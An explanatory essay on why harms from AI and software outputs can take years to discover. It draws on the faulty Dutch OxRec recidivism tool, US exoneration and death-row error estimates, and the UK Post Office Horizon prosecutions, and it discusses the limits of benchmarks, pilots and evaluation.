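# Evaluating AI systems whose harms appear years later

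## Why can a harmful AI error take years to show?

Courts, hospitals, lenders and public agencies act every day on AI outputs such as risk scores, scan readings and credit ratings. An organisation that relies on an output it did not produce is a *downstream institution*. Many errors in these outputs come to light within hours or days, but some take years, either because the damage develops slowly or because nobody recognises it when it happens. *Late harm* is harm that occurs, or that someone discovers, years after the AI output that contributed to it. Anyone judging a system before its release therefore has to do so without seeing the outcomes that matter most.

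### A risk score in the Dutch probation service

In 2018 the three Dutch probation organisations started using OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool). It uses personal characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend within two years, and gives a percentage and a label of low, medium or high. Oxford researchers had fitted the formula to records of Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. OxRec is very simple by current standards, and the probation service maintained that it was not AI because it does not keep learning once in use. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security disagreed, since the EU's AI Act does not require an AI system to keep learning, and classed OxRec as a high-risk AI system.

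The inspectors examined the software in 2025 and reported the results in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). The program had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison. It also used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of the 0.571 the developers had published. Version history, code and design documents showed that both faults dated from the launch in 2018. The Dutch version also left out two variables in a way that distorted individual scores. It counted nobody as having a severe mental illness, and it gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, which was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one.

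As a result, OxRec had never returned the probability that its developers intended. The inspectors simulated every possible combination of inputs and estimated that the label for general reoffending was wrong in about 21% of cases, too low in 14% and too high in 7%. The label for violent reoffending was wrong in about 6% of cases.

The wrong numbers reached prosecutors, courts and the prison service through probation officers' reports. The software automatically copied the percentage and the label into each report, then immediately asked for the officer's own judgement. In 2023 and 2024 officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year, and their judgement matched its label 78% of the time. Judges use the reports to set sentences and decide on early release (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The inspectors found OxRec estimates in 97 published rulings, but Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings.

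In 2020 there was an early chance to examine OxRec more closely. The law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that one of its inputs, a score for the person's neighbourhood, could stand in for ethnicity. That year Van Nispen, a member of the lower house of parliament (the Tweede Kamer), asked about the tool. The minister replied that a scientific study had found its accuracy to be within the range one may expect of such instruments, but that study had tested OxRec before the probation service put it into use. By 2020 the program that officers used had been wrong for two years, and it stayed wrong for another five.

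### Four stages of delay

A harmful AI error enters the public record only after the harm occurs, someone discovers it, someone attributes it to the system, and someone reports it. Each step can take time, and any of the last three may never happen.

*Discovery delay* is the time between an error and someone recognising it. It was about seven years for the first OxRec scores but a few months for scores from spring 2025, because one inspection exposed the whole run at once. *Reporting delay* is the time between that recognition and the error's entry in a registry or database. According to written answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the inspectors warned the probation service and the ministry in mid-2025 and delivered their final report in December, and the service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. On 15 December 2025, the government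 Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* page still listed the tool as "in use" and had a blank field for an impact assessment. The OECD's entry in its international incident database, *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026), carries the date of the pause, so a researcher who counted incidents by entry date would place an error from 2018 in 2026.

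Attribution is the hardest step here. The inspectors did not study how far the wrong scores had changed advice or sentences. In its reply to them, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) says that nobody can now find out, because officers always based their advice on a human judgement that no one can reconstruct. This seems right about the advice and the sentences, but someone could still rerun the correct formula on old files where the answers survive and list the people who got the wrong label. Even so, many of the OxRec errors that harmed people probably belong to the *never-discovered share*, the fraction of harmful errors that nobody will ever recognise.

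The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, industrial chemicals that company toxicologists linked to liver changes in rats around 1961. PFAS were in food packaging and drinking water before public research caught up. Exposure raised the risk across a population, but it is very hard to identify the cause of any one patient's illness. The essay's AI example is software that consistently ranks certain job candidates a little lower, which is much harder to notice than an outright rejection. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI over users' whole lives, adds that a system's effects over many years are hard to separate statistically from the effects of income, schooling and surroundings, and from differences between generations.

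### Immediate harm, late harm and the missing answer

A harmful error can take years to show because the harm is discovered late or because it happens late. A wrongful conviction harms the person on the day of the sentence, but the harm is discovered later, often through an *exoneration*, the official clearing of a convicted person after new evidence of innocence. Somebody could in principle have found the harm straight away by looking again at the evidence. If software overlooks a small tumour, the patient may feel well for years, and the injury comes when the disease has spread beyond easy treatment. A second look at the scan before then might reveal the error, but the harm would not have happened yet.

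OxRec could cause both quick and delayed harm. A suspect whose score is too high might lose their freedom within weeks, while a score that is too low might contribute to the release of someone who commits an assault a year later.

Harm can also build up slowly through many outputs, none of them clearly wrong. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. The paper warns that a sample of answers with nothing unacceptable in it doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. It adds that a change in the user doesn't prove harm, since good advice changes people too, so evaluators have to name the adverse outcome in advance.

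Judging whether an output is wrong requires *ground truth*, the correct answer to compare it with. The 21% for OxRec compares the program with the formula it should have run. It does not measure how often predictions about people turned out wrong, although DutchNews.nl wrote that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". Even a correct implementation of the formula would have misjudged many people, and finding out how many requires waiting two years to see who reoffends.

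Waiting does not always reveal whether a prediction was right. A study may end before an outcome that could still occur has appeared, which is called *right censoring*. A patient who is well after twelve months therefore counts as "no cancer so far", which differs from "no cancer". Decisions can also hide outcomes. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and statisticians use the term *selective labels* for outcomes that are seen only for people who received one decision. A decision can also change the outcome itself. Suppose OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, correctly marks a man as high risk, the court orders treatment, and the treatment works. He does not reoffend, so the correct prediction looks like a false alarm. This is a *treatment-altered outcome*, which no longer shows whether the prediction was right because the action that followed the prediction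 changed it.

### What benchmarks and short pilots measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an answer key, and a pilot is a trial in a real workplace that usually lasts weeks or months. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the first-order effects of AI, such as whether an immediate output is accurate, from second-order effects, the long-term consequences of people using it. According to the paper, benchmarks measure only first-order effects. Testing with users can capture some second-order effects, but measuring lasting change requires programme evaluation, the method used to judge a social policy in operation.

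An AI system can score well in testing and still cause serious harm years later for several reasons. The simplest is that the system tested differs from the one put into service, as happened with OxRec. The OxRec study reported AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. OxRec had reached 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, which the inspectors class as "limited". AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and a fault that shifts a whole group's scores up or down doesn't change the order within that group. Catching such a fault requires a check of calibration, which tests whether about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% reoffend. Nobody repeated either check on the running system.

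The answer key can also be wrong. If the key for a set of scans records what radiologists concluded at the time, a system that misses the same tumours they missed is scored as correct on those scans.

A harmful error can also be too rare to show up in a pilot. If an error seriously harms one person in a thousand, a pilot with 500 people has about a 61% chance of containing no such case. At OxRec's rate of use, the same error would harm about 44 people a year, or some 300 in seven years. Even a pilot that included a victim would miss the harm if the pilot ended before the harm appeared.

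Recent reviews suggest that few evaluators look beyond this horizon. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) surveyed published measures for AI ethics and found that many capture a single moment. Apart from a few papers that tracked energy use or carbon emissions, none discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for how people interact with the system. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% involved any statistical testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" and mentions error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. Commercial pressure probably widens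 the gap. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that the incentive to deploy fast pulls developers towards existing benchmarks and away from understanding how a system behaves over the long run.

There is less direct evidence of late harm than these figures might suggest. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 deployments in which strong test results did not lead to real-world usefulness. One is a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which missed 67% of cases despite strong internal validation. But sepsis shows itself quickly, so a hospital that compared alerts with diagnoses could have noticed the failure soon. The paper uses the term "temporal collapse" for evaluators mistaking a snapshot for a lasting result. Its six examples mostly concern learning and skills, such as students who complete tasks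 with an AI assistant and retain little. *Position* (2026), a paper on chatbots and well-being, makes a similar argument about regret and over-reliance that build up over many conversations. Neither paper measures how long errors stay hidden in courts or at lenders, so that evidence has to come from the institutions' own records.

Evaluators have a few ways of coping with missing outcomes. They can use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement in place of a later one, as when a cancer trial measures tumour shrinkage instead of survival. They can also use *post-market surveillance*, the organised collection of evidence about a product after its release. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of reports to a US database that helped to reveal a heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to new dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. That inflammation usually appears within days,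 though, when doctor and patient still have the injection in mind. Few people would connect an injury with software used seven years earlier. Once someone has found a method or product to be faulty, an institution can re-examine past cases in a *look-back review*. A regulator can also grant *conditional approval*, permission to deploy that lapses or is withdrawn unless specified later evidence arrives.

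### Four conditions that lengthen the delay

OxRec's faults lasted seven years, even though its developers had published the formula and every weight, and the probation service stated in each report that it had used the tool. Four conditions seem to explain this, and there is reason to expect them elsewhere, though a single case cannot show how much each one contributes.

A suspect could read "medium, 35%" in the report, but nothing on the page showed that the figure came from the wrong formula. The officers could not easily spot the error either, because their software did not display the weights and they often never learn whether the people they advise on reoffend.

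Someone who notices an error can do little about it without the means to contest it. To challenge an OxRec score, a defendant would have had to find the scientific paper, redo the calculation and persuade a court that the official program was wrong. Van Dijck had the expertise and published an article in a professional journal, but in the five years that followed, the service took no steps to measure or reduce possible discrimination.

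The institution also presumed that the output was correct. A training podcast told officers that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. Officers had to give reasons for departing from the score, and some told the inspectors that using OxRec meant they had to think and justify less. The presumption was much stronger when British courts convicted sub-postmasters based on records from the Post Office's Horizon accounting software.

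Finally, no single person or body in the three organisations was responsible for the algorithms, nobody validated them periodically, and the software tests were too weak to catch the swap. In its press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid said the flaws had gone unnoticed for years because of this lack of monitoring. They were found when someone from outside read the code during the inspectorate's first investigation of algorithms.

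## How long do wrongful convictions stay hidden, and how many are never found?

Criminal courts have unusually good records of errors that took years to discover. Most of the known causes are human, such as lying witnesses and police officers who hid evidence. The records are still useful for judging AI, because every wrongful conviction looked correct to a court at the time, and researchers have the dates for thousands of them. For people on death row, researchers can also estimate how many wrongful convictions nobody has found.

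### What the Registry counts

The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three US universities, tries to list every known US exoneration since 1989, about when DNA testing became available. Under its coding guide, *Interpreting Registry Data*, a case qualifies only if the authorities have freed a convicted person from every consequence of the conviction by declaring the person innocent, granting a full pardon, acquitting them or dismissing the charges. A pardon, acquittal or dismissal counts only if evidence of innocence has emerged that the original court did not have. The official who clears the person need not give that evidence as the reason, so a few people on the list may be guilty.

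Toglia, Helm and colleagues analysed the list in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (2026), when it held 3,797 exonerations. A separate collection holds another 475 from before 1989. Perjury or a false accusation contributed to about 65% of the cases since 1989, official misconduct to about 61%, and false or misleading forensic evidence to 29%. Around 80% of the cases had more than one cause.

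The National Registry of Exonerations' biggest gap is people whose wrongful convictions still stand. It also leaves out people who won an appeal on a legal error without new evidence of innocence. A separate Groups Registry covers exonerations that stem from one pattern of official misconduct, and it gained two groups with 54 people in 2024, according to the Registry's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

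The Registry's report on 2025 counts 97 exonerations, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013. Levy (2026) reprints long extracts from the report in *April 14*, a post on a blog about forensic errors. False or misleading forensic evidence contributed to 39 of the 97 cases, or 40%, up from 29% in 2024. The share rose because total exonerations fell much more steeply than the number of these cases, which dropped from 44 to 39. The share is also a poor measure of forensic work today, since many of the convictions are decades old. Juries in Pennsylvania convicted Subramanyam Vedam of murder in 1983 and again in 1988. He spent more than 40 years in prison before his lawyers exposed mistakes in the state's analysis of the victim's bullet wounds.

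### Years in prison and years until exoneration

Toglia and colleagues put the total time that exonerees have spent in prison since 1989 at 35,457 years, an average of 9.35 years each. The Registry counts these "years lost" from the first conviction to release, excluding earlier time in custody. The average for 2024 exonerees was higher, at 13.5 years, probably because 58% of them had homicide convictions, while murder accounts for 39% of the whole Registry.

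A wrongful conviction can stand long after the person leaves prison. Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*, reprints the case of Sherman Townsend, whom a Minnesota court convicted of burglary in 1998 after a man in the neighbourhood said he had seen Townsend run from the house. Townsend later met this man in prison, and the man admitted that he was the burglar and had lied to confuse the police. Townsend was released in 2007, after nine years in prison, but the state did not pardon him until July 2025, 27 years after his conviction.

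Kerry Max Cook's case in Texas took even longer. In 1978 he received a death sentence for murder, and in 1999 he agreed to plead guilty in return for his release. Two months later, DNA results linked another man to the victim's clothing. The state's highest criminal court declared Cook innocent in 2024.

In both cases there was strong evidence of the error about two decades before officials acted on it. The time from conviction to exoneration therefore includes both discovery delay and the first part of reporting delay, the legal fight to clear the person. The Registry records the dates of the crime, arrest, conviction, release, exoneration and posting of each case, but its guide describes no date for when anyone first recognized the error. The closest is the year a witness recanted. A special mark means that at least a year passed before anyone who might work on the case professionally learned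 of the recantation.

The last part of the reporting delay, from exoneration to entry in the Registry, is easier to measure. In March 2025 the Registry knew of 147 exonerations from 2024. By April 2026 it had found eleven more, raising the count by about 7% to 158. A quarter of the 196 cases it added during 2024 were exonerations from earlier years. The Registry expects the 2025 total to grow too. A 7% rise would bring that total to about 104, so late entries probably explain only a little of the fall from 2024.

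### An estimate from death sentences

Counting exonerations cannot give the error rate of criminal convictions, because hardly anyone re-examines most convictions. About 95% of felony convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, usually in routine hearings where nobody presents evidence. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues therefore studied death sentences, which get the most scrutiny, in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (2014). Courts review every death sentence on appeal, and prisoners almost always have a lawyer for as long as they are on death row. Death sentences made up less than 0.1% of US prison sentences but about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012.

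The study covers all 7,482 people who received a death sentence in the United States from 1973 to 2004. Their status at the end of 2004 was as follows.

| Status | People | Share | Average years on death row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% | 10.5 |
| Off death row but still in prison | 2,675 | 35.8% | 5.4 |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% | 10.7 |
| Died on death row of other causes | 298 | 4.0% | 7.7 |
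| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% | 6.7 |

The 1.6% figure underestimates the rate of wrongful death sentences. Many of the people still on death row had arrived recently, and some of them would be exonerated later. Others had their death sentences reduced to life in prison, and most lawyers and courts then stopped looking at their cases.

The researchers first tested whether exonerations become rarer once the threat of execution ends. Of the 117 exonerations, 107 came from proceedings that began while the prisoner still faced execution, and only 10 from proceedings that began afterwards. Yet more than a third of all the prisoners had moved off death row by the end of 2004. The researchers then fitted a Cox model, which compares how often an event happens in two groups at the same time since conviction and lets a person move from one group to the other. The hazard ratio was 0.131, meaning that people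 who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about an eighth of the rate of those who did. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.064 to 0.266, so even at the upper end their rate was only about a quarter as high.

The study then estimated what share of prisoners would be exonerated if all of them stayed under threat of execution indefinitely. It used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical research for cases that drop out of observation early. The method divides the exonerations at each point after conviction by the number of prisoners still on death row at that point. Suppose one of 100 prisoners is exonerated in year 5, half of the others then move to life sentences, and one of the remaining 50 or so is exonerated in year 10. A simple count gives 2%. The estimator treats the second exoneration as one in 50 and gives about 3%, because it assumes that those who left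 would have been exonerated at the same rate as those who stayed.

For the death row records, the method gives 4.1% by 21.4 years after conviction (95% confidence interval, 2.8% to 5.2%). Gross and colleagues call this a conservative estimate of the share of people sentenced to death who were innocent.

If the 4.1% estimate is right, about 307 of the 7,482 people were innocent. For about 190 of them (62%), no proceedings that led to exoneration had begun by the end of 2004. The estimate's confidence interval implies a share between 44% and 70%. Some of these people may have been exonerated since then, but the researchers expect that the great majority of innocent prisoners who were resentenced to life never will be. The 62% figure is the closest the exoneration data come to measuring the share of wrongful convictions that are never discovered, and it comes from the cases US courts examine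 most carefully.

### Objections to the 4.1%

The calculation assumes that people who left death row were about as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues doubt this. They think executed prisoners were less likely to be innocent, because courts and lawyers check more carefully as an execution approaches, and that prisoners moved to life sentences were more likely to be innocent, because judges and governors sometimes reduce a sentence when they doubt guilt. These differences would bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the group moved to life sentences is nearly three times as large as the executed group.

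To see how much this matters, the researchers started from the 2.2% of prisoners who would be exonerated within 21.4 years if nobody who was executed or resentenced ever could be. They then assumed that resentenced prisoners would have had twice that chance if they had stayed on death row, and that executed prisoners would still have had none. This raised the total to 4.4%. If the resentenced prisoners' chance was instead 3.9%, or 1.77 times 2.2%, the total is 4.1%. Because 3.9% is slightly below the estimate for death row as a whole, the 4.1% result doesn't require resentenced prisoners to be unusually likely to be innocent. If their chance was only 2.2%, though, the total would drop to about 3.3%.

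A sceptic could also argue that exonerations might become rarer after resentencing because few innocent people are left in that group, even if lawyers search just as hard. The researchers reply that resentencing should concentrate innocent people there. They admit that much of the evidence for this is anecdotal, but cite interviews with jurors in which lingering doubt about guilt was the best available predictor of a life sentence. Their explanation of the hazard ratio seems more likely, since prisoners often lose their lawyers when they leave death row, but the ratio alone can't settle the question.

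Exoneration is also an imperfect sign of innocence. The researchers knew of one exonerated person who later turned out to be guilty. If 10% of the people exonerated were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%, and if 20% were, to 3.3%. The opposite mistake, counting an innocent person as guilty, is probably more common. The calculation assumes that anyone who spent over 21.4 years on death row without being exonerated was guilty, and 216 people had stayed longer than that. A reviewer suggested a different model, in which only some prisoners ever get a campaign to clear them. The researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test but said it needed more complete data.

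The study does not give a rate for other crimes. Police and prosecutors may pursue weak cases more readily when someone has died, which would make the error rate higher for murder than for burglary, but no data confirm or refute this.

### Other estimates

Other estimates for the most serious crimes are similar. Gross and O'Brien had found earlier that 2.3% of death sentences from 1973 to 1989 led to exoneration by the end of 2004, without adjusting for cases still undiscovered. Risinger estimated that DNA would have cleared 3.3% of defendants sentenced to death from 1982 to 1989 for murders that included rape, if samples had been available in every case. He based this on only 11 exonerations. Toglia and colleagues cite a range of 1% to 5% for capital cases, and rates of about 11% from a few studies of specific settings, such as cases with DNA evidence.

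US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia gave an outlying estimate of 0.027%. It was calculated by dividing the known exonerations at the time, almost all of them for murder and rape, by all felony convictions, including those for drug possession and tax evasion. The figure is so low mainly because hardly anyone had looked for errors in most of those convictions.

### What makes the wait longer

Gross and colleagues counted 143 exonerations of people sentenced to death since 1973. These came 1 to 33 years after conviction, with an average of 10.1 years. Among the 117 in the main study, the average time to release was 8.6 years for those exonerated while under threat of execution and 13.8 years for those who had already left death row. These averages exclude people still waiting to be exonerated, so they understate how long exoneration will take for the full group.

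Death row exonerations rose from an average of 3.03 a year in 1973–1999 to 4.29 a year in 2000–2020, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence By the Numbers* (2019). The increase could come from more wrongful convictions, better efforts to find them, or the larger number of old cases that had built up by then.

Several studies have found that Black exonerees wait longest. Braden (2024), in *In Pursuit of Innocence*, cites 2018 Registry figures showing that Black exonerees spent an average of 10.7 years in prison and White exonerees 7.2. Braden also compared the time from conviction to exoneration in 489 cases from 2008 to 2018. Black exonerees waited longer than White ones, and the difference was statistically significant.

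A second analysis estimated the odds of waiting more than 1,000 days, the median, while taking account of the crime and the causes of the conviction. Black exonerees had about 1.5 times the odds of a wait this long, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. A conviction for a violent crime roughly doubled the odds, and a grossly inadequate defence lawyer raised them by about 80%. Official misconduct raised them by about 60%, but this was not statistically significant either. So part of the racial gap may come from differences in charges and legal help.

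The sample limits how far these findings generalize. A median of under three years is very short compared with the more than nine years that the average exoneree in the Registry spent in prison, and 39% of the cases were drug crimes, which tend to move faster. Everyone in the sample had also been exonerated, so the analysis cannot show who is never exonerated.

There is reason to expect misconduct to lengthen the wait for exoneration, because a prisoner can't use evidence that the police or prosecutors have concealed, but Braden could not confirm that it does. The extracts in Levy show that officials had failed to disclose evidence favouring the defence in 55 of the 97 exonerations in 2025.

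Braden's model had no variable for false confessions, but individual cases suggest that courts can go on believing one for decades. Sandra Hemme falsely confessed to a murder in Missouri in 1980, when she was 20, and prosecutors did not disclose evidence that pointed away from her. She had served more than 43 years when a court dismissed her case in 2024. In Chicago, six men convicted in 1988 and 1989 were exonerated in 2025. Detectives had used violence to get false confessions, and DNA from the murder weapons later excluded all six men. One of them had already died in prison. The Registry featured these cases in its annual reports, so they are probably more extreme than most.

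Ordinary appeals rarely uncover wrongful convictions sooner, because US appeal courts mostly check whether the trial followed the rules rather than reconsider the facts. Toglia and colleagues report that of the first 200 people cleared by DNA evidence in the US, only 28 had won any relief on appeal. Courts had upheld the other convictions, often calling the evidence of guilt "overwhelming".

### What exonerations can show about AI tools

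Discovery depends on how hard people look, and this is the clearest finding that carries over to AI. Innocence organisations or conviction integrity units (teams in prosecutors' offices that re-examine old cases) took part in 93 of the 147 exonerations in 2024. The number of exonerations without their help has been fairly stable since 1989, so they probably account for much of the growth in exonerations, although the National Registry of Exonerations points out that some of their cases would have succeeded anyway. Similarly, courts in the United Kingdom quashed 260 of the convictions in the national registry of miscarriages of justice, more than half of the total, after a referral from the Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body that only began work in the 1990s.

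A low count of known errors may therefore only mean that nobody is searching. The European registry lists just 15 Dutch exonerations since 1970. Dutch courts may make few mistakes, but the Netherlands also has very strict rules for reopening cases, and its advisory committee on closed cases cannot reopen them.

If discovery falls by seven-eighths when a prisoner moves from death row to a life sentence, wrongful convictions for minor crimes must surface very rarely. Only one of the 147 exonerations in 2024 was for a misdemeanour. Guilty pleas make discovery even harder, because there is often no trial record to re-examine and the person has apparently admitted the crime.

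Minor cases can come to light when somebody checks them in bulk. In Harris County, Texas, many people pleaded guilty to drug possession before a laboratory had tested what they were carrying, and the tests later found no illegal drugs. The county's conviction integrity unit noticed the pattern, and well over a hundred exonerations followed in the four years to 2016. These people had little chance of clearing their names individually. However, their cases had independent test results on file, and many AI outputs have nothing comparable.

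AI's role in a wrongful conviction would be hard to find in the Registry, because none of the six contributing factors in its coding guide covers software or AI. The factors are false confession, false or misleading forensic evidence, inadequate legal defence, mistaken witness identification, official misconduct, and perjury or false accusation. The nearest code, "DATA", is in a separate category for what first made the police suspect the person, and it covers any database search, including one done by hand. If a face recognition program suggested the wrong man and a witness then picked him out of a line-up, the case would probably appear under mistaken identification. A researcher would have to read the written case summaries to find the program, and it would appear there only if someone had discovered its role.

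Deciding what caused a wrongful conviction is hard even for well-studied kinds of evidence. The Registry and the Innocence Project, a legal organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people, examined the same 340 or so DNA exonerations. They disagreed in 24 cases about whether forensic science had contributed to the wrongful conviction, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Wrongful Convictions and DNA Exonerations*.

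Many harmful AI outputs in criminal justice would never lead to an exoneration. A wrong score from a tool such as OxRec may keep a person in prison for extra years, but the conviction is still correct, so the case falls outside the Registry.

Exonerations also cannot be used to calculate a tool's error rate. The calculation requires the number of cases in which courts or police used the tool and the number of errors in those cases, including undiscovered ones. The Registry has neither number. A developer who divided the known wrongful convictions by all uses of a program would repeat the mistake behind the 0.027% figure.

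If few or no exonerations so far involve recent AI tools, that is not reassuring, because exonerations can take many years. Suppose a court convicted someone in 2024 because of a faulty AI output, and the case took as long to resolve as the average 2024 exoneree spent in prison. It would reach the Registry around 2038. The exoneration could come sooner if someone traced many convictions to the same program, as happened with the Post Office's Horizon software, which accounts for 97 of the 420 cases from England and Wales in the UK registry.

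## What happens when software evidence is wrong?

The Post Office's Horizon accounting software contained no AI, but it is one of the best cases for studying what courts do with faulty software output. Hundreds of people faced charges based on its figures, and a public inquiry later obtained records of what its maker and its owner knew.

### The Horizon prosecutions

Self-employed sub-postmasters run most Post Office branches. In 1999 the Post Office began to install Horizon, software built by ICL, which Fujitsu owned. Horizon recorded every sale and payment and worked out how much cash the branch should hold. If the till held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. Faults in Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing.

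Between 1999 and 2015 prosecutors brought more than 900 cases that relied on Horizon figures. The Post Office brought about 700 of them itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the loss and ran the prosecution. Many sub-postmasters had covered earlier shortfalls from their savings. Some had then signed accounts they knew did not balance, so that they could open their branches the next morning. That exposed them to a charge of false accounting, and many pleaded guilty to it so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft.

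Fujitsu's support engineers logged faults in the system from its early years. One fault, later named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could corrupt transfers between a branch's tills and wasn't fixed until 2006, about six years after it appeared. In a civil dispute over the branch at Cleveleys in Lancashire, an outside IT expert, Jason Coyne, read the branch's calls to the helpline and concluded that most of them concerned system failures. The Post Office settled that case in 2004 and continued to prosecute other people.

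In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates helped found a campaign group. An internal Post Office report of August 2010 defended Horizon and advised against an independent review. It warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court, and that prosecutions would have to stop if the Post Office seemed to doubt Horizon. That autumn, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a newly found fault that caused errors in branch accounts, and a note of the meeting mentioned that it could affect court cases. In November a judge sentenced Seema Misra, a pregnant sub-postmaster who had blamed Horizon at her trial, to 15 months in prison.

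In July 2013, Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants advising the Post Office, reported that software defects had affected 76 branches. A week later Simon Clarke, a barrister also working for the Post Office, advised that the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins had known of faults and had not told the courts about them when he gave expert evidence. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting after this, but the people it had already convicted did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020.

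The proof came from a civil lawsuit that Bates and 554 others brought. Experts compared the branches' complaints with Fujitsu's error log and incident records, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely without the sub-postmasters knowing.

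Even then, clearing people one at a time was slow. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one day in April 2021, but by January 2024 only 93 people had been cleared. A television drama that month caused a public outcry, and in May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. The Act quashed all convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions, including the type of offence, its date and who had prosecuted. It left out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld. Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some guilty people too. Scotland passed its own law.

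The Act cleared people before anyone had a complete list of them, so it also required the government to take reasonable steps to identify them. Officials had to work from old and incomplete court files, and some of the people had moved or died. A compensation scheme for those cleared opened in July 2024. Several hundred people had applied by the middle of 2025, but probably not everyone who was entitled to the money. The government was still working on the inquiry's recommendations in late 2026. The Cabinet Office's page *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), which links to a public dashboard of those recommendations, was updated on 13 October.

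Fujitsu's engineers logged some faults as they appeared, so the discovery delay for those faults was short. Most of the two decades that followed were reporting delay, because what the engineers knew did not reach defendants and courts. For many individual shortfalls, though, nobody can now say whether the cause was a software fault, a mistake at the counter or theft.

### Checks that could have exposed the faults earlier

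The easiest check would have been to search Fujitsu's error log before each prosecution for faults that matched the branch, the dates and the pattern of the shortfall. The experts in the civil case did much the same years later. An earlier search would not have caught a fault that nobody had logged yet, but it would have given many defendants a reason to ask for more information.

Investigators could also have compared Horizon's figures with records from other sources, such as customers' receipts, bank records and cash deliveries. A Horizon printout cannot reveal an error in Horizon, but Post Office investigators often treated it as proof of theft. Looking for the missing money would also have helped. In many cases, investigators found no sign that the sub-postmaster had spent or hidden any.

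Unlike any single court, the Post Office could see how many respectable people with no criminal record were reporting unexplained losses after the new software, Horizon, arrived. A sudden rise in shortfalls per branch after the installation should have prompted an independent review, which the 2010 report advised against. The rise alone would not have proved that Horizon was at fault, since a better system might also uncover more theft.

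### The presumption that computers work correctly

English law made these checks easier to skip. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party to prove that a computer had been operating properly before a court could use a statement the computer had produced. Parliament repealed the section just as the Post Office was installing Horizon. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise.

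A defendant can rebut this presumption in theory, but the company that runs the software usually holds the evidence of a fault. A defendant who cannot identify a particular fault will struggle to persuade a judge to order the company to search for one. The Post Office also told many of the accused sub-postmasters that nobody else was having problems.

It is less clear that section 69 would have saved them. The courts had let non-experts who were familiar with a computer vouch for it, so a Post Office employee might well have satisfied the test. In its press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025), the government blames the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that changing the presumption could not protect against a party that misleads the court. This is partly right, but a prosecutor who has to show that a system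 is reliable must at least ask its engineers about known faults, and the presumption removed the need to ask.

The press release announced a 12-week call for evidence, which opened on 21 January 2025. The government asked how the law should define computer evidence and whether it should treat text messages and social media posts differently from output that software generates itself. The government worried mainly about delay, because a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents and a duty to prove that every device worked could slow many prosecutions.

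Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* gives the text of an amendment to the bill proposed by Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer. The amendment would have abolished the presumption and let a court admit computer evidence in three situations: nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the minister about other countries. According to the letter, French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has met formal test protocols. Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice still functioned in such countries.

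The amendment seems to address most of the worry about delay, since courts would admit undisputed messages and emails without testing them. But the same exception also weakens it. A sub-postmaster who pleaded guilty never challenged the Horizon figures, so the court would have had no reason to test them.

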